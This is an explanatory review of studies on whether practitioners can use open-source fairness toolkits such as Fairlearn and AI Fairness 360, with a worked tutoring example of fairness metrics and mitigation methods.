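# Can practitioners use open-source fairness toolkits? The usability studies, their methods and their findings

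## What fairness toolkits do and how their usability is studied

A fairness toolkit is a free software library that measures how differently a machine-learning model treats groups of people, and most toolkits also offer ways to reduce the differences. Such a model is a program that finds patterns in past records and uses them to make predictions about new cases, such as which patients will need close care or which job applicants a company should interview. These predictions can serve some groups worse than others. Weerts, Dudík and colleagues (2023), in *Fairlearn*, give the example of a system that recommended patients for a care programme and was less likely to pick Black patients than white patients who were equally ill. They call this an allocation harm, because the system withheld a resource. They use the term quality-of-service harm when a system works less well for one group, as when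 image-recognition software makes more errors on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men.

IBM, Microsoft and Google have all published fairness toolkits. These are intended for practitioners, meaning people who build, test or evaluate models or software as part of their job. Since about 2019, researchers have studied whether practitioners can use them.

### From a table of data to a fairness metric

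Suppose a school district wants a model that picks out students for extra tutoring. (The setting comes from a task that Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits*, gave to practitioners. The numbers further down are hypothetical.)

The practitioner first loads a table with one row per student. Some columns hold information such as earlier grades and absences, and one column, the label, records whether the student needed help. Next the practitioner names a sensitive attribute, a characteristic such as sex or race, to compare the model's results across groups. Deleting the sensitive attribute's column would not make the model fair, since other columns can carry the same information. The practitioner then trains the model with an ordinary library, often the Python package scikit-learn. Its `fit` command trains the model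 on the data, and its `predict` command returns predictions.

None of this requires a fairness toolkit, which practitioners usually start using once there are predictions to examine. In Fairlearn, one of the two toolkits this section describes, the main component is `MetricFrame`. It takes a performance measure, such as the error rate, and three columns of equal length: each student's actual outcome, predicted outcome and group. It splits the rows by group and computes the measure for each group. The practitioner can read the results group by group or condense them into a fairness metric, a single number that summarises how differently a model or dataset treats the groups.

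If the measured disparity looks too large, the practitioner may apply a mitigation algorithm, which changes the data, the model's training or its outputs to reduce the disparity, and then measure again. In AI Fairness 360's *tutorial credit scoring*, newcomers follow the same steps with German credit records. They check the training data for bias between applicants aged 25 or older and younger applicants, apply a mitigation algorithm and check again.

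The practitioner has to make several decisions in this sequence. According to the project description on the *Fairlearn* page of PyPI, the public index of Python packages, the data scientist needs to specify the relevant groups. Somebody must also decide what counts as "needing help", which metric to compute and how large a gap is too large.

### A worked example

The district tests its model on 100 students in group A and 100 in group B. The model selects 40 students in A and 20 in B to be offered tutoring.

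| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Need help, selected | 35 | 15 |
| Need help, not selected | 15 | 10 |
| Do not need help, selected | 5 | 5 |
| Do not need help, not selected | 45 | 70 |
| Total | 100 | 100 |

Demographic parity asks whether the model selects the same share of each group. Write Ŷ = 1 for a student whom the model selects and G for the student's group. Demographic parity then requires P(Ŷ = 1 | G = g) to be equal for every group g. The demographic parity difference is the gap between the highest and the lowest selection rate:

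40/100 − 20/100 = 0.40 − 0.20 = 0.20

This calculation ignores which students needed help, which equalized odds takes into account. Y is 1 for a student who needs help and 0 for one who does not. Equalized odds requires P(Ŷ = 1 | G = g, Y = y) to be equal across groups, both for y = 1 and for y = 0. When y = 1, this probability is the true positive rate, the share of students needing help whom the model selects. When y = 0, it is the false positive rate, the share of students not needing help whom the model selects.

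In group A, 50 students need help and the model selects 35 of them, a true positive rate of 35/50 = 0.70. In group B, the rate is 15/25 = 0.60. The false positive rates are 5/50 = 0.10 in A and 5/75, or about 0.07, in B. The true positive rates differ by 0.10 and the false positive rates by about 0.03. Fairlearn's *Common fairness metrics* page explains that the equalized odds difference is the larger of these two gaps, here 0.10.

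Suppose the district acts on any gap above 0.15. The model then fails demographic parity but passes equalized odds. Other measures calculated from the same table give different results. The model offers 0.8 tutoring places per student in need in both groups (40/50 and 20/25), so an official who wants to allocate tutoring by need would see no gap. The model is more accurate in group B, where it is right about 85 students, than in group A, where it is right about 80.

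The disagreement remains if the district tries to repair the model. To bring the demographic parity difference to zero without changing the selections in group A, the model would have to select 40 students in B. Only 25 students in B need help, so at least 15 places would go to students who do not need them. Whichever 40 students the model picked, the equalized odds difference would exceed 0.15, so the corrected model would fail the test that the original passed. A smaller correction could satisfy both limits. If the model selected 25 students in B, 18 of them in need, the demographic parity difference would be 0.15 and the equalized odds difference 0.02. But the district would have to find five more tutoring places and a model accurate enough to make those selections.

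The right metric depends on facts about the school that are not in the software. Fairlearn's guide suggests demographic parity where the data are known to contain biases, and equalized odds where the historical data are sound and false positives and false negatives matter about equally. It also describes a looser criterion, equal opportunity, which compares only true positive rates and suits cases where a false positive does much less harm than a false negative. Tutoring might be such a case, because a false positive wastes a place on a student who doesn't need it, while a false negative leaves a struggling student without tutoring.

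The label can also be misleading. Suppose the "needs help" column comes from teachers' referrals, and teachers overlooked 15 struggling students in group B, none of whom the model selected. The real number in need in B is then 40, of whom the model has reached 15, so the true positive rate is 0.375. Measured against real need, the equalized odds difference is about 0.33, but the toolkit would still return 0.10 because it uses the recorded labels. Social scientists call this a problem of construct validity, which Fairlearn's *Fairness in Machine Learning* page describes as the extent to which a measurement captures what it is meant to measure.

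A practitioner can also run a function correctly and draw the wrong conclusion by looking only at the overall figure. In a well-known study of graduate admissions at Berkeley in 1973, men had a higher acceptance rate than women overall, yet only four of 85 departments showed a bias against women and six showed one against men. Women had applied more often to departments that were harder to get into. A practitioner who computed demographic parity only for the whole university would have missed this. Computing it for every department would have meant using small samples, and each added comparison would have raised the chance that some gap was an accident.

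Practitioners also often borrow the "four-fifths rule", treating a model as fair if the lowest selection rate of any group is at least 80 percent of the highest. The tutoring model, with a ratio of 0.5, would fail. But the rule comes from United States federal employment law, where failing it is preliminary evidence of discrimination, and Fairlearn's maintainers consider it invalid outside that setting. Even in employment, passing does not establish that a selection process is fair.

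### Where mitigation can act

Mitigation algorithms intervene before, during or after training.

Pre-processing changes the data before the model learns from them. One method, reweighing, gives each row of the training table a weight, so that some students count for more than others. If the training data had the same make-up as the example, students in group B who need help would be 12.5 percent of the rows. If need and group were unrelated, their share would be 18.75 percent, so reweighing gives each of them a weight of 1.5. Students in group A who need help get a weight of 0.75. In the weighted data, both groups appear to need help equally often. That makes sense if the recorded difference comes from uneven referrals, but much less sense if group A really has twice as many students in difficulty. Another pre-processing method, Fairlearn's `CorrelationRemover`, transforms the other columns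 to remove their linear correlation with the sensitive attribute.

In-processing, which Weerts and colleagues call in-training, builds the fairness requirement into the learning process. Fairlearn's `ExponentiatedGradient` wraps around an ordinary learning algorithm and retrains it on differently weighted versions of the data to find the most accurate result that keeps a chosen gap, such as the gap in false negative rates, under a set limit. Adversarial methods train two neural networks together. One predicts which students need help, and the other predicts each student's group from the first network's output. Training also adjusts the first network to make the second less accurate.

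Post-processing changes how a trained model's output is used without changing the model itself. Fairlearn's `ThresholdOptimizer` treats the model's predictions as scores and sets a separate cut-off for each group. The district might offer tutoring to students in group A who score above 0.6 and to students in group B who score above 0.5. This is convenient when a team has bought a model or cannot retrain it. However, the system needs each student's group to make a decision, and two students with the same score can get different decisions.

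Some of Fairlearn's algorithms randomise some of the model's decisions, because many fairness criteria can't be met exactly otherwise. The same student's record could then produce an offer on one run and none on the next. The algorithms have mathematical guarantees about how close they can bring a metric to zero, but according to Fairlearn's *Mitigations* page, "this does not mean that the results are fair."

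### Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360

Fairlearn is one of two toolkits that come up throughout the research. It began in 2018, when Miro Dudík of Microsoft Research wrote a Python package to accompany a research paper on the method behind `ExponentiatedGradient`. According to Fairlearn's *About Us*, Dudík, Hanna Wallach and their collaborators then tried to bring the package into industry and found that the need it met was fairly rare. Practitioners more often wanted help assessing a model and guidance for their own field. The project shifted towards measurement and worked examples, and in 2021 it moved from Microsoft to independent community governance.

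Fairlearn's functions resemble scikit-learn's, and its assessment results are tables in pandas, the standard Python library for tabular data, so a practitioner who knows both libraries has few new conventions to learn. The *Mitigations* page lists only six algorithms. The documentation discusses social context at length, and Weerts and colleagues write that the right decision may sometimes be not to deploy a system. According to Fairlearn's *Frequently asked questions*, the library can't automatically recommend a mitigation algorithm, and its developers have no concrete plans for detecting bias in datasets. The newest version that the page lists is 0.14.0, dated 8 June 2026.

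IBM released AI Fairness 360 (AIF360) in 2018 to gather methods from fairness research in one place. *AI Fairness 360* (2018), the paper that introduced it, describes more than 71 metrics and nine mitigation algorithms, with techniques drawn from eight published papers. LF AI (2020), a foundation that hosts open-source AI projects, accepted it as an incubation project together with two other IBM toolkits. Unlike Fairlearn, AIF360 has metrics for datasets as well as for models, metrics of individual fairness (whether similar people get similar treatment) and detectors that search for the subgroup that a model treats worst. There is also a version for the programming language R. Deng and colleagues report that IBM recommends the toolkit only for problems in which a model allocates something or assesses risk and the sensitive attributes are well defined.

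AIF360 has two interfaces. The older one uses its own data format. The newer one follows scikit-learn, and AI Fairness 360's *Getting Started* guide says that it is the preferred interface and that all future development will take place there. It does not yet include everything in the older interface, and it does not always work smoothly with scikit-learn. AIF360 keeps each person's sensitive attribute in the table's row labels, but many scikit-learn steps return a grid of numbers without row labels. AI Fairness 360's *scikit-learn-Compatible API Reference* warns that placing such a step before an AIF360 step will often cause an error. A practitioner who first rescales the students' grades, a routine operation, could run into this error. The toolkits also use different terms. AIF360 uses "protected attributes", and many of its functions require the user to specify which group is "privileged",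 while Fairlearn uses "sensitive features" and compares the groups without ranking them first.

As of autumn 2026, the latest AIF360 release on PyPI was version 0.6.1, from April 2024. Other toolkits include Aequitas, which focuses on audits and reports, and the What-If Tool, an interactive program for exploring how a model behaves. Researchers have focused most on Fairlearn and AIF360, partly because both can measure unfairness and help mitigate it.

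### What researchers can observe

Whether practitioners can use a toolkit is a question of usability, which is how well the intended users can learn the tool and complete tasks with it. If a data scientist at the school district can load the student table, obtain the correct equalized odds difference and understand what it means, the toolkit is usable for that person, at least for that task. Usability doesn't guarantee adoption. The same person may never open the toolkit again because nobody asks for the figure or the deadline is too close. Effectiveness is whether using a tool achieves its purpose, in this case a fairer model or less harm than there would have been without it. Downstream impact is what happens to the students once the district acts on the model's decisions, which depends on teachers and timetables as well as software.

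Good results on one of these do not guarantee good results on the next. A team could find a toolkit easy to use, run it every month and never change a model because of it. The team could also lower a metric in a way that helps no student, as with the 15 wasted places in the example above.

Researchers have mostly studied usability and adoption, and their methods record different things. In interviews, practitioners describe their work and difficulties in their own words, and researchers can ask follow-up questions. Researchers learn what practitioners remember and think they need, but do not see the work itself. In surveys, researchers can ask more people the same questions and count the answers, but these are still self-reports and are usually shorter.

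In a simulated scenario, participants make decisions in an invented work situation, such as whether to approve a model after reading a fairness report. Researchers can observe participants' choices as well as their opinions, but participants know that these choices affect nobody. In a think-aloud session, participants carry out a task with the toolkit while saying what they are thinking, so researchers can see which pages they open, where they get stuck and what they believe a number means. These sessions are slow to run and analyse, which tends to keep the number of participants small. Observing someone use an unfamiliar library for an hour may also reveal little about how they would use it after ten weeks.

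In a heuristic evaluation, experts inspect the tool without involving users. They check it against a list of criteria, such as whether error messages explain how to recover, and record the problems they expect users to have.

Code mining examines the traces developers leave in public software projects. For *Fairness Set and Forgotten* (2025), Cannavale, Voria and colleagues listed the functions that toolkits such as Fairlearn and AIF360 offer and marked each one as serving measurement or mitigation. They then searched GitHub for projects that import those functions and checked each project's change history to see when a call to one of them appeared and how long it stayed. The method shows what people did in their own projects with no researcher watching, but not why they did it, unless they left a comment. It also misses the private code of companies, hospitals and school districts.

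## Interviews and surveys about several toolkits, 2019 to 2021

*Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems* (Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2019) is a study of what practitioners in industry needed. The team interviewed 35 people on 25 product teams at ten large companies, then analysed 267 responses to an anonymous survey. Few companies can have used a fairness toolkit for long by then, since IBM had released AIF360 only in 2018. Four of the five authors worked at Microsoft Research, including Miroslav Dudík and Hanna Wallach, who also worked on Fairlearn. The team knew of only one earlier study of practitioners' difficulties with fairness, whose interviewees worked in the public sector on systems such as predictive policing.

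### How Holstein and colleagues gathered their evidence

The researchers first interviewed six product managers for half an hour each. They defined "fairness" only if a manager asked, because they wanted to hear the managers' own ideas of it. If a manager could not recall a fairness problem, the researchers asked whether there might be one that nobody had noticed, or whether anything else surprising had happened. Some managers then realised that they did have relevant experiences.

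The other 29 interviews lasted 40 to 60 minutes. The participants ranged from data scientists and engineers to designers and executives, and they worked on products such as chatbots, speech recognition, web search and tutoring software. For each stage of making a product, from collecting data to fixing problems, the interviewers asked participants to recall a specific episode and explain how their team had dealt with it. They then asked participants to imagine going back to that moment with an oracle that could answer any question, so that participants would not limit themselves to help they believed already existed. For example, an engineer on an automated essay-scoring product wanted to know which schools to collect essays from. The model needed high-scoring essays by African American students, which were rare in the team's data, and the engineer wanted to find them without paying to have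 every essay scored.

To find participants, the researchers looked for news stories about biased products and contacted the teams responsible. They also emailed people they knew at more than 30 companies and asked everyone to pass the invitation on, a method known as snowball sampling. Many contacts declined. Some feared their company would be named in the press, and others worried about revealing trade secrets.

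The survey went to contacts at more than 40 companies and to online machine learning communities. Of the 287 people who started it, 20 dropped out before completing any section beyond the background questions, which left 267. The questions depended on earlier answers, so that, for instance, only respondents whose teams had found a fairness problem were asked about fixing one.

### Where research tools and industry needs diverged

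Most fairness research at the time focused on improving algorithms while treating the training data as fixed, but many interviewees said their teams looked to the data first. In the survey, 65 percent of respondents said their team had some control over collecting or selecting data, and 58 percent of that group said the team already considered fairness when doing so. Among the 21 percent whose teams had tried to fix a fairness problem, 73 percent said they had tried collecting more data, which was the most common approach.

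Teams did this largely by guesswork. A product manager working on image captioning called the process "hope and trial and error". A developer on the same team said that their first estimates of how much data they needed were often wrong, which is a problem when each answer takes two weeks. On another captioning team, a developer treated data collection as a last resort because of its cost. The toolkits could do little to help either team. In the tutoring example, Fairlearn or AIF360 could show the school district that its model misses more of the struggling students in group B, but not how many more records the district needs or which schools they should come from.

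The tutoring example also requires a record of each student's group, and many teams lacked such data. Holstein and colleagues note that privacy law and school policies typically bar companies that serve American schools from collecting sensitive attributes such as race or gender. Of the respondents who saw the question, 70 percent said that tools for checking fairness without individual demographic data would be "very" or "extremely" useful. Some teams had tried substitutes. One team working on automated hiring built a program to guess people's sex and ethnicity from their names and IP addresses, but decided not to use it because it was unreliable. Other teams tried figures for whole regions or organisations but soon gave up for lack of time. One interviewee added that the make-up of a school may be a poor guide to a product's users if only the gifted or remedial students use it.

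Even a team with good demographic data had to know which groups to compare. A technical director said that people usually start with ethnicity and gender, but that for software that grades writing, the difference between native and non-native speakers may matter more. A developer whose captioning system misidentified celebrities from some countries said that the team could not tell which photographs to add because nobody on it knew what a celebrity from Taiwan looked like.

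Many of the problems were also ones that fairness metrics do not capture. Researchers had concentrated on allocation harms, such as unfairly denying someone a loan or a job. Teams working on search, chatbots and captions worried more about representational harms, in which a system repeats a demeaning or stereotyped association. One captioning system often labelled female doctors as nurses. The team replaced both words with "healthcare professional", which required no mitigation algorithm. A web search team tried to change the results for "CEO", which were mostly pictures of white men, but many people in user studies objected to the company "manipulating" what they saw.

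Other obstacles came from the companies themselves. Only 21 percent of survey respondents said that their team gave fairness "a lot" or "a great deal" of priority, and 36 percent said it gave none. Most interviewees said that their employers did not generally reward work on fairness, and they often did it in their own time. They wanted numbers partly to persuade colleagues that a problem existed. A toolkit can supply these numbers if the practitioner finds a suitable metric and has time to compute it. One software engineer's method was to release the model and see whether "someone raises hell online". In the survey, 51 percent of respondents said it was very or extremely accurate that their teams often discovered serious problems only after releasing a product.

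The survey percentages are based on groups of very different sizes. The table below gives approximate numbers of people, calculated from the published percentages and the total of 267.

| Response | Respondents who saw the question | Respondents who gave this answer |
|---|---|---|
| Wanted more help identifying relevant groups | 214 (80%) | 132 (62%) |
| Wanted tools to pool knowledge of fairness problems across teams | 190 (71%) | 127 (67%) |
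| Wanted tools for checking fairness without individual demographics | 184 (69%) | 129 (70%) |
| Team had found a possible fairness problem | 168 (63%) | 82 (49%) |
| Team had fairness metrics or performance indicators | 69 (26%) | 16 (23%) |
| Team ran automated fairness tests | 69 (26%) | 14 (20%) |
| Wanted more help comparing ways to fix a problem | 56 (21%) | 30 (54%) |

"Wanted" here means that the respondent rated the help as at least "very" useful. For each form of support that Holstein and colleagues asked about, between 52 and 71 percent of respondents chose one of the top two ratings, which is good evidence that demand was broad. The ratings are poor evidence of priorities, though, because respondents could endorse one form of support without giving up another. For example, they do not reliably show that auditing without demographics (70 percent) mattered more than help with choosing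 a remedy (54 percent), especially as different people answered the two questions.

### Lee and Singh's comparison of six toolkits

In a March 2021 talk, *Landscape and Gaps in Open Source Fairness Toolkits*, Michelle Seng Ah Lee, a doctoral student at Cambridge, presented a paper written with Jatinder Singh, one of her supervisors (Lee, 2021). Lee and Singh examined whether existing toolkits were fit for purpose in commercial settings. They compared six prominent toolkits, held a focus group, conducted semi-structured interviews (in which the researcher prepares questions but can depart from them) and ran an anonymous survey of data science and machine-learning practitioners.

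In *The Landscape and Gaps in Open Source Fairness Toolkits*, a set of seminar slides about the paper, Thirunahari describes how these parts fitted together. Lee and Singh used the focus group to find out which toolkits were well known, then reviewed the features of the six they selected. Next they asked practitioners who had dealt with fairness problems what an ideal toolkit would do and how well each of the six met their needs. These were interviews, and the survey was meant to check the results with a larger group and explore some of them further. Thirunahari criticises choosing toolkits by popularity because it leaves out lesser-known ones that might have met some of the needs.

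*Exploring Fairness Interventions in Open Source Projects* (2025) lists AIF360 and Google's What-If Tool among the six toolkits. Fairlearn was probably another, since the consultancy Deloitte contrasts it with AIF360 in a summary of the findings. *Exploring the Landscape of Fairness Interventions in Software Engineering* (Mim, 2025) adds that the comparison covered each toolkit's programming languages, licence and algorithms. Lee's abstract and these later accounts do not give the number of participants, how Lee and Singh recruited them or how many dropped out, so they do not show how common each complaint was.

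The Deloitte summary, which is also the source of the interviewees' words quoted below, needs some caution. Thogmartin (2021), in *Benchmarking Model Guardian*, used Lee and Singh's findings to promote Deloitte's fairness product, setting each weakness of the free toolkits beside a strength of the paid one. Lee worked part-time at Deloitte's British firm, according to her University of Cambridge profile. This does not show that the findings are wrong, but Deloitte had a commercial reason to choose the most damaging quotations. Thirunahari's slides, which do not promote a product, list most of the same gaps.

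The most prominent complaint was the steep learning curve. Thogmartin reports that all six toolkits required users to learn a great deal before they could start, and that one interviewee expected to need "at least weeks of reading" to catch up on the literature. The difficulty lay partly in the subject, since a data scientist may find it easy to call a function for equalized odds and still not know whether equalized odds suits the case. The toolkits gave limited guidance on choosing a metric. They were also built on different ideas of fairness, so a newcomer who tried two of them could find the same problem framed in two different ways. Thirunahari also lists inadequate documentation and support among the shortcomings, as well as the difficulty of finding a suitable toolkit.

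Practitioners also found that some of the toolkits' displays overwhelmed users with information, while others oversimplified complex results. They wanted help explaining the output to colleagues without technical training, which matters in companies where a manager or lawyer who never uses the toolkit has to approve a model. Lee and Singh warned that a badly designed toolkit could "engender false confidence in flawed algorithms", and an oversimplified display could do this.

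The third group of complaints was about coverage. The toolkits dealt with building and evaluating a model and largely ignored earlier stages such as data collection. This agrees with what Holstein and colleagues had heard from a different group of practitioners, which makes the finding more credible. Practitioners also wanted support for more complex algorithms. For mitigation, the toolkits offered only technical remedies and limited information about the alternatives. A company whose marketing reaches too few older customers, for instance, may do better to change the marketing than to reweight the records. Thogmartin adds that some technical remedies may conflict with anti-discrimination law. Setting a separate cut-off for each group, as Fairlearn's `ThresholdOptimizer` does, is a likely example.

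Finally, practitioners found the toolkits hard to fit into their own work. An interviewee complained that much of one tool was tied to its developers' example data, so adapting it to a new case took "a lot of extra work". Others could not plug a toolkit directly into an existing system, partly because of data security. A bank, for example, may strictly limit which software can access customer records, so a toolkit that runs well on public data can still be unusable there.

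### What recollections and opinions can establish

Interviews and surveys have some advantages over direct observation. Lee and Singh could ask the same people about six toolkits, whereas watching each person learn all six would have taken far longer. Holstein and colleagues learned that companies seldom rewarded fairness work, which they would have been unlikely to discover by watching someone compute a metric for an hour. By asking about the oracle, they also learned of needs that no existing tool met. A usability test of Fairlearn in 2019 might have uncovered confusing function names, but participants would have been given a table that already listed everyone's group, so the test would have missed the teams that had no such table. Mim argues that later researchers have relied too heavily on set tasks and should ask more about practitioners' own experience with the tools.

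The main weakness of these methods is that they rely on memory. The product managers first reported no fairness problems, then thought of some after another question, which shows how much the answer depends on the prompt. Survey respondents had no interviewer to prompt them. About half of those who saw the question said their team had found a possible fairness problem, but that figure excludes any problems that respondents had forgotten or never considered fairness problems. Among those who reported none, 80 percent suspected they might have missed some.

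The samples are also unlikely to represent the industry. Holstein and colleagues acknowledge that their interviewees may have been unusually motivated, since they recruited some of them from teams whose products had already attracted bad publicity. They argue that the findings therefore show obstacles that even motivated people face. This reasonably defends the list of obstacles, but it gives little support to the survey percentages. If people who care about fairness were more likely to answer the survey, the true share of teams that make it a high priority could be well below 21 percent. Snowball sampling may also have led several colleagues to answer about the same team. Because the survey was anonymous, it is hard to tell whether the 82 people who reported a fairness problem came from 82 different teams or fewer.

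Some figures are even less reliable because they come from small subgroups. The finding that 23 percent had fairness metrics rests on about 16 people. If the 56 people who answered one question had been a random sample of practitioners, a result of 54 percent would have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. The sample was not random, so the real uncertainty is larger. Later surveys have not always been bigger. Deng and colleagues, for example, had 56 respondents.

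It is also unclear how well the participants in Lee and Singh's study knew the toolkits they were judging. The interviewees had experience of fairness problems, but had not necessarily used any of the six toolkits on a project. The remark about weeks of reading sounds like a forecast. It may be accurate, but someone who tried the toolkit might have obtained a first result in an afternoon and then misread it, and an interview about expectations would not reveal the quick result or the misreading. Deng and colleagues describe the study as one of practitioners' "perceptions and desires" and note that there had been little research into how people use the toolkits in practice.

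Uneven reporting makes studies of this kind hard to compare. *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (2025) reviews earlier work on fairness in industry and finds that some researchers describe their interview coding in more detail than others. Some give only participants' ages, or senior job titles for a few of them, so readers must guess how experienced the group was. Experience affects how to interpret the findings, since a complaint about the learning curve means something different from a recent graduate than from someone with ten years of practice.

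### Which gaps the toolkits have since narrowed

Fairness software has changed since both studies, and it clearly covers more types of model. Mim examined 62 public repositories of fairness software and found tools for a wide range of models, from traditional classifiers to large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Coverage is still uneven, since most of the tools in an earlier analysis by Mim and colleagues were mainly for traditional classification. A team with a chatbot may now find a tool it can use, but that tool may not be in the toolkit its company already knows.

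Guidance has improved in places. Fairlearn's documentation now discusses when demographic parity or equalized odds is appropriate, which addresses part of the complaint about choosing a metric. Its *Further Resources* page lists books and papers for newcomers, which helps them decide where to start but doesn't shorten the weeks of reading. AIF360 includes tutorials and examples, according to the Rutgers AI Ethics Lab's *algorithmic fairness testing tools* glossary. Its newer interface should help practitioners who already use scikit-learn.

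It is harder to tell whether the learning curve has become less steep. Mim still calls it steep in 2025 but cites Lee and Singh as evidence, so the claim rests on interviews about versions that were at least four years old. Mim also lists integration into users' workflows as an open problem.

Of the needs that Holstein and colleagues found, those at the start of the process have changed least. AIF360 can measure bias in a table of data, but neither it nor Fairlearn can help a team decide what data to collect. `MetricFrame` still requires a group for every person in the table. A company that makes tutoring software and is not allowed to record its students' race would have no racial group to enter.

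## Decisions in simulated scenarios, 2020 to 2022

When practitioners talk about their own work, each describes a different project, so if one data scientist finds a fairness report clear and another finds it baffling, the cause could be the report, the project or the person. In a simulated scenario, the researcher removes some of these differences by giving every participant the same situation, the same data and often the same toolkit output.

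A researcher could give 20 practitioners the results of the tutoring model and ask whether the school district should use it. If all 20 see the same page and disagree, the disagreement comes from the people. If the researcher randomly gives ten of them a table and the other ten a chart, a difference between the groups' answers may come from the display. With so few people, though, only a large difference would be good evidence of that. Suppose seven people in the chart group and four in the table group approve the model. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide more than a third of the time.

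The researcher also makes some decisions that practitioners find hard. In the scenario, somebody has already collected the data, recorded each student's group and decided which groups to compare. Holstein and colleagues' interviewees had trouble with all three tasks, and a study that does them for participants can't show how they would have managed. Because their choices have no real consequences, participants may also be careless, or more principled than they would be with a deadline and a client.

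### Twenty practitioners and an invented decision

In *Towards Fairness in Practice*, Richardson, Garcia-Gathright and colleagues (2021) asked 20 machine-learning practitioners to make critical decisions in a simulated scenario using fairness toolkits. They surveyed and interviewed the participants about their views. The team found the toolkits "incredibly impactful on users' decision-making" but concluded that the design and presentation of the fairness results needed much improvement.

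The toolkits were probably Aequitas and Google's What-If Tool. *A Framework for Fairness* (Richardson and Gilbert, 2021), a review with the same first author, mentions a paper in which practitioners tried these two and gave feedback. Aequitas calculates metrics for each group and can colour the groups according to whether the disparity passes a set threshold for "fair" or "unfair". In the What-If Tool, the user can edit one person's record to see how the prediction changes, or view simulated results under several fairness rules. Practitioners can read a verdict directly from Aequitas, which might sway their decision even when the threshold does not suit the case.

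The study may have taken place at Spotify. Richardson's CV lists a 2020 internship there that included a user study of fairness tools, with two of the paper's co-authors as mentors. Spotify's *Lessons Learned from Algorithmic Impact Assessments in Practice* reports that the company's researchers and product teams examined which toolkits could work with its recommendation systems and found that the toolkits needed further work to be practical. If the 20 participants came from those teams, they may have been dissatisfied partly because Aequitas was a poor match for their work. It evaluates classification models, which sort cases into categories, while a music service mostly ranks songs.

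Richardson and colleagues used the feedback to write a rubric, a set of criteria for judging a toolkit. Its contents probably resemble a list that Richardson and Gilbert compiled from this and other studies of what practitioners want. According to that list, a toolkit should:

- work with many kinds of prediction task, model and data
- both detect and mitigate bias
- intervene at different stages of a project
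- leave the choice of fairness and performance criteria open
- offer several types of explanation
- recommend next steps
- come with demonstrations and tutorials

Most of these items concern what a toolkit offers, so a toolkit could meet all of them and still lead its users to a poor decision. The request for recommendations is also harder to meet than it looks, because the right choice depends on facts that no toolkit contains.

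Later researchers have objected that the participants reviewed results that Richardson and colleagues had curated for them, and did not operate a toolkit. On that view, the findings are about reading a fairness report. A manager who approves models may only need to read the report, but the data scientist who has to produce it could get stuck long before it is finished.

A tool can strongly influence decisions without improving them. Richardson and Gilbert describe an experiment in which researchers hid a model's unfairness by leaving the features that users would object to out of its explanation. Users' trust rose almost tenfold. In another study in their review, people who had not absorbed the tutorials made wrong assumptions about the data and failed to find its problems. They had little confidence in their own work but trusted the tools, partly because the tools were publicly available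 and produced visualisations. To find out whether a toolkit improves people's decisions, researchers need a way to score their choices.

### How fairkit-learn narrows the choice

Johnson, Bartola and colleagues (2023), in *Fairkit, fairkit, on the wall, who’s the fairest of them all?*, scored the models that people chose. They had built a toolkit, fairkit-learn, on top of scikit-learn and AIF360, and compared it with both. The user lists some learning algorithms, the settings to try for each, the metrics that matter and, optionally, some of AIF360's mitigation algorithms. Fairkit-learn then runs a grid search, training a model for every combination, and plots the Pareto-optimal ones.

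A model is Pareto-optimal if no other model in the search is at least as good on every chosen metric and better on at least one. Suppose the school district trains four models. Model P is the one from the worked example, which made correct predictions for 165 of 200 students. The other three are hypothetical.

| Model | Accuracy | Demographic parity difference |
|---|---|---|
| P | 0.825 | 0.20 |
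| Q | 0.81 | 0.08 |
| R | 0.79 | 0.12 |
| S | 0.75 | 0.03 |

Q is both more accurate and closer to parity than R, so nobody who cares only about these two numbers should choose R. The other three are Pareto-optimal. Moving from P to Q adds three mistakes among the 200 students and cuts the gap by 0.12. Moving from Q to S adds another 12 mistakes and cuts the gap by only 0.05. The district can ignore R and see how many mistakes each step adds, but it still has to decide how much a mistake matters relative to the gap.

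Johnson and colleagues give an example with COMPAS, a set of criminal defendants' records used to predict who will reoffend. Fairkit-learn trained about 80 models and kept seven. The chart plots accuracy against disparate impact, the same ratio of selection rates that the four-fifths rule uses. A user could raise the ratio from 0.45 to 0.69 by accepting a fall in accuracy from 68 to 63 percent.

Johnson and colleagues present this design as an answer to Lee and Singh's findings. Users who know scikit-learn already know most of the commands, and a chart of seven models is less overwhelming than a list of 80. But the seven are optimal only for the metrics that the user selected. If the district had compared its models on equalized odds, model R might have been the best of the four, and a chart drawn for demographic parity would have left it out. A search through thousands of models will also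 find some that score well by luck, so a careful user would test the chosen model again on new records.

### What the 54 students did

The participants were 54 students (30 undergraduates and 24 graduate students) on an advanced software engineering course, who did the study as homework. They averaged about two years of Python experience. Twenty-six had used scikit-learn, one had used AIF360 and none had used fairkit-learn. One participant had worked in industry as a data scientist.

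Every student used all three tools, each on a different dataset. The datasets were COMPAS, the German credit records of 1,000 people, and the 1994 census records of 48,842 American adults, from which a model predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. Johnson and colleagues fixed the comparison groups in advance; in the credit data, for instance, they treated men aged 25 or older as the privileged group. They divided the students into six groups, one for each possible order of the tools, so that no tool would always benefit from what students had learned earlier. If the six groups were equal in size, 18 students used each tool on each dataset.

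For each dataset, the student received a Jupyter notebook, a document that combines text with runnable code. It began with a tutorial on the tool. Students then had to find the model they believed was the most accurate, the one they believed was the most fair, and the one that best balanced the two. They reported the model they had chosen, its scores and their reasons. The researchers also recorded changes to the notebooks, so they could check some of the answers against what students had done.

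Johnson and colleagues then calculated accuracy and several fairness scores for the chosen models and averaged them over the three datasets. They also compared the models students chose using fairkit-learn with scikit-learn's default models, which the researchers trained without changing any settings.

| Comparison | Fairness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Fairkit-learn choices and default scikit-learn models | Fairkit-learn better on every metric, by as much as 0.30 when students sought a balance | Fairkit-learn higher by 0.04 to 0.07 |
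| Choices of the fairest model with each tool | AIF360 generally best, then fairkit-learn, then scikit-learn | Not a goal of the task |
| Choices of the best-balanced model with each tool | Fairkit-learn generally best | Almost no loss with fairkit-learn |

Students using AIF360 did better when fairness was the only goal, even though fairkit-learn includes all of AIF360's learning and mitigation algorithms and students could, in principle, have found the same models with either tool. Johnson and colleagues do not find this surprising, since AIF360 is designed mainly for fairness and fairkit-learn for balance. Seeing accuracy on one axis of a chart may have led students to give up some fairness even when nobody had asked them to. The researchers acknowledge that people sometimes failed to pick the fairest model even when they had the information in front of them.

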